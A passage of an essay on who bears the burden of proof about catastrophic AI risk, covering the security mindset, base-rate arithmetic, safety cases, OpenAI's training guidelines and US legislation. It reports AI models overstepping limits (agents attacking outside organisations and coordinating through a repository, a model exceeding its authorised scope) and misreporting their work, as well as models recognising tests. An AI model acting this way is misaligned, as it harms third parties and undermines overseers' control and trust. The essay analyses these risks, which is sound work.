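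The public debate has been cruder. Tom's Hardware's *AI leaders clash over safety fears* reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called the fears "made up". It also notes that Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic warning that AI could kill everyone by 2030, released no documents to prove it. Internal documents could show that a company was careless, but they could hardly establish what a future system will do. To support his prediction, Coxon would need the kind of argument Thorstad asks for.

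### The security mindset

Yudkowsky puts the burden of proof on the people who build the system. In two dialogues published in 2017, he discussed the "security mindset", a term he borrowed from the computer security expert Bruce Schneier. Many engineers try to imagine attacks and block each one, while an engineer with a security mindset looks for a design whose safety depends on a few assumptions that other people can check. For example, a website could keep its users' passwords in a locked file and hope that nobody opens it. A safer design stores only scrambled versions that are very hard to turn back into passwords, so a thief who opened the file would gain much less. By this standard, AI developers who cannot think of a way for their system to go wrong have shown very little about whether it is safe.

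There are good reasons to make the developer prove that a system is safe. The developer chooses the design, runs the tests, holds the records and receives the profits, while critics outside the company usually can't examine the system. The most convincing proof that a system would seize power would be that it had done so, so if critics had to prove danger first, they might succeed only once it was too late.

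Computer security experts know that attackers exist, but people disagree about whether training an AI produces anything like an attacker, which weakens the comparison. Nobody asks a tailor to prove that trousers will not explode, and Garfinkel thinks catastrophic AI could turn out to be a similarly unnatural failure. People also use software every day that nobody has proved secure, and if developers had to prove that an AI was safe beyond doubt, its benefits to medicine and science might never arrive.

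Someone with a security mindset could answer that developers should guard against an attacker they can't rule out, even if they don't believe it exists. That is reasonable, but we then need to know how likely the attacker is and what guarding against it would take.

Developers' optimism needs evidence too. Amodei writes that the risks of AI can be made very small if people make the right choices. thezvi complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and that he has to believe it because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. thezvi grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. The difficulty premise is about whether they will do the same for much more capable systems.

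### The record of ordinary technologies

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but spread gradually and stayed under human control. On this view, anyone who expects AI to be an exception has to explain why. Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They argue that an AI system would have to perform reliably in less important jobs before anyone gave it control over something important.

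History is a reasonable place to start, but it can't support a very low estimate by itself. Suppose we count 30 transformative technologies, none of which caused an existential catastrophe. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating a probability from a run of past cases when we know nothing else, gives 1/32, or about 3 per cent, for the next one. That is not far below Carlsmith's 5 per cent. Someone with other grounds for thinking that new technologies are safe would get a lower figure, but that figure would depend largely on those grounds. The record also can't include a technology that killed everyone, since nobody would be left to study it.

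Ordinary technologies also differ in how much proof people demand. Aircraft makers have to satisfy regulators before they carry passengers, but most software makers don't. Nick Reese, formerly of the US Department of Homeland Security, suggested in the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that we should judge AI as we judge airlines, remarking that people don't tolerate commercial aircraft crashes but do tolerate significant AI failures. If we treated AI as a normal technology like aircraft, developers would have to prove more than they do now. Someone who prefers the comparison with software could reply that regulators should impose such duties on particular uses of AI, such as driving or medicine, and not on the underlying models.

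The events of 2026 only partly fit the historical view. The idea that people will extend trust gradually does not cover a system that causes harm during training or testing, before anyone has trusted it with a job, as most of the agents in July's attack did. According to the Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*, AI systems from several companies have independently attacked outside organisations, and the UK's AI Security Institute accidentally launched an attack while testing a model. But the damage was limited and the companies changed their practices within weeks, which is how people have usually learned to handle new technologies.

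### How much proof each conclusion needs

Some of this disagreement comes from addressing different questions. Thorstad mainly disputes a prediction about the future, while the security mindset concerns whether to build or run a particular system. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely needs high credence that alignment is hard, but someone who wants precautions may need only modest credence.

We can work out how high the credence in the difficulty premise must be by keeping a forecaster's figures for the other premises and changing only that one. If alignment were certain to be difficult, Carlsmith's total risk estimate would be 12.8 per cent and Garfinkel's 2.7 per cent. Soares's would be 81 per cent on the three-step version of his estimate, in which he gives the other two steps 85 and 95 per cent. The table shows the credence in the difficulty premise needed to reach each total.

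| Total risk to establish | With Carlsmith's other figures | With Soares's | With Garfinkel's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | impossible | 62% | impossible |
| 5% | 39% | 6.2% | impossible |
| 1% | 7.8% | 1.2% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.12% | 3.7% |

With Carlsmith's figures, no amount of evidence about alignment could make catastrophe more likely than not, so anyone who says it is likely also has to defend higher figures for the other premises. The amount of evidence needed also depends on the credence a reader has to reach. A reader who starts with a credence of 5 per cent in the difficulty premise needs evidence about 31 times more probable if the premise is true than if it is false to reach 62 per cent, but only 1.6 times more probable to reach 7.8 per cent.

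How much precaution a risk justifies depends on the stakes. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, which is roughly a year of the world's economic output and surely too low, and some precaution would reduce the risk by a tenth. The precaution would be worth $500 billion at Carlsmith's 5 per cent estimate of the risk, $40 billion at Garfinkel's 0.4 per cent, and $2 million at Thorstad's 0.00002 per cent. If Thorstad became certain that alignment was difficult but changed no other estimate, the precaution would be worth about $2.2 billion. Precaution can therefore be justified even when there is a great deal of doubt that alignment is difficult, but with enough doubt it would not be worth the money.

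The same arithmetic applies to people who claim that AI is safe. With Carlsmith's other figures, the total risk is below 0.1 per cent only if the probability that alignment is difficult is below 0.8 per cent. Even Garfinkel, one of the more sceptical reviewers, puts that probability at 15 per cent. In the wide range between those figures, nobody has shown either that alignment is hard or that it is easy enough.

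### Safety cases

A developer can show that one system is safe without settling whether alignment is hard in general. Engineers do this with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from industries where failures can kill people, and they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to operate the system.

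OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) says that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

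The guidelines also require a dissenting report, according to 卜's Chinese news article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A member of another team has to look for holes in the case, make their own estimate of the risk, and write up the objections, and the training team has to answer them. Senior reviewers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then examine the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff find a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, they have to be ready to pause every affected run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

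The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines that cover some of the evidence a case should contain. They say developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a rate at which they would block the run. Developers should also hide the model's chain of thought from automated graders, so that training doesn't teach the model to write reasoning that looks harmless. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deploying the finished model.

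OpenAI had already begun to act on the principle. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that in August the company held back its largest planned run to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". Its decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra also put the burden of proof on the developer, because nobody had to prove that the model would cause a disaster. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model exceeded its authorised scope and was worse than its predecessor at telling users honestly what it had done. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, saying the model would not have been good for users. Narayanan and Kapoor could cite that as an example of a company treating AI like any other product.

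A developer can make a safety case without showing that its model is aligned. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it relies heavily on sandboxes, and it trains frontier models without live internet access. At each stage, the company has to show that all the protections together are enough. A case that rests on containment may need revising whenever the system becomes more capable.

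Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to using safety cases to control the speed of AI progress. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgement while under great pressure to let companies continue, so companies would probably carry on as before with a stamp of approval. He also thinks that a rule that blocks only dangerous deployments acts too late, much like planning to brake near the edge of a cliff and finding the brakes weaker than expected.

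If no convincing case for a dangerous model were possible, a strict reviewer would refuse every one, so Westover's objection depends on reviewers being lenient. The objection also shows that a system can be easy to align and still hard to certify. Developers may fail to make a good case because the system is misaligned or because nobody knows how to check whether it is aligned.

In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026), Austin Long, a doctoral student who works among safety engineers at the University of York, explains why checking is hard. Safety engineers first decide which parts of the world belong to the system and which belong to its environment. They then argue that the system is safe under specified conditions, usually assuming that people use it as intended. Long argues that applying these methods to a highly capable AI immediately raises unsolved scientific problems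 in agent foundations, the theory of what agents are and how they reason. July's attack illustrates the difficulty of separating a system from its environment, because the repository where the agents left messages belonged to their environment but became part of how they worked together.

A safety case also depends on the people who write it. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn. Quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson says that companies are not being nearly careful enough and that the remedy has to change their culture, not just add specific rules or new laws.

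### What developers must show by law

Legal duties are weaker than the ones OpenAI has set itself. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework each year that explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, according to Aesop Academy (2026), a website that covers AI. A developer can explain its methods without showing that they work. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework that maps its practices to this law and to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The risk assessments it describes cover released models and, in some cases, internal models that might get around oversight. Only the assessments of internal models could have covered the unreleased model behind most of July's attack.

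In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote on OpenAI's behalf that the company wants Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements tied to what a model can do. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they cross certain capability thresholds. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

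Critics question whether the companies should write the test they have to pass. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*) that many of the companies' views on safety are genuine, but that the companies are also vulnerable to cheaper rivals, which strict rules might hold back. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit partly address this concern. The Los Angeles Times reports that under Amodei's plan the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, so they could check a developer's evidence without relying on its summary.

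A binding federal duty is some way off. After the November 2026 elections, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours wrote in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But President Trump opposes binding regulation, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes. Democrats will hold 56 seats, so they would need 11 Republicans even if every Democrat voted for the bill.
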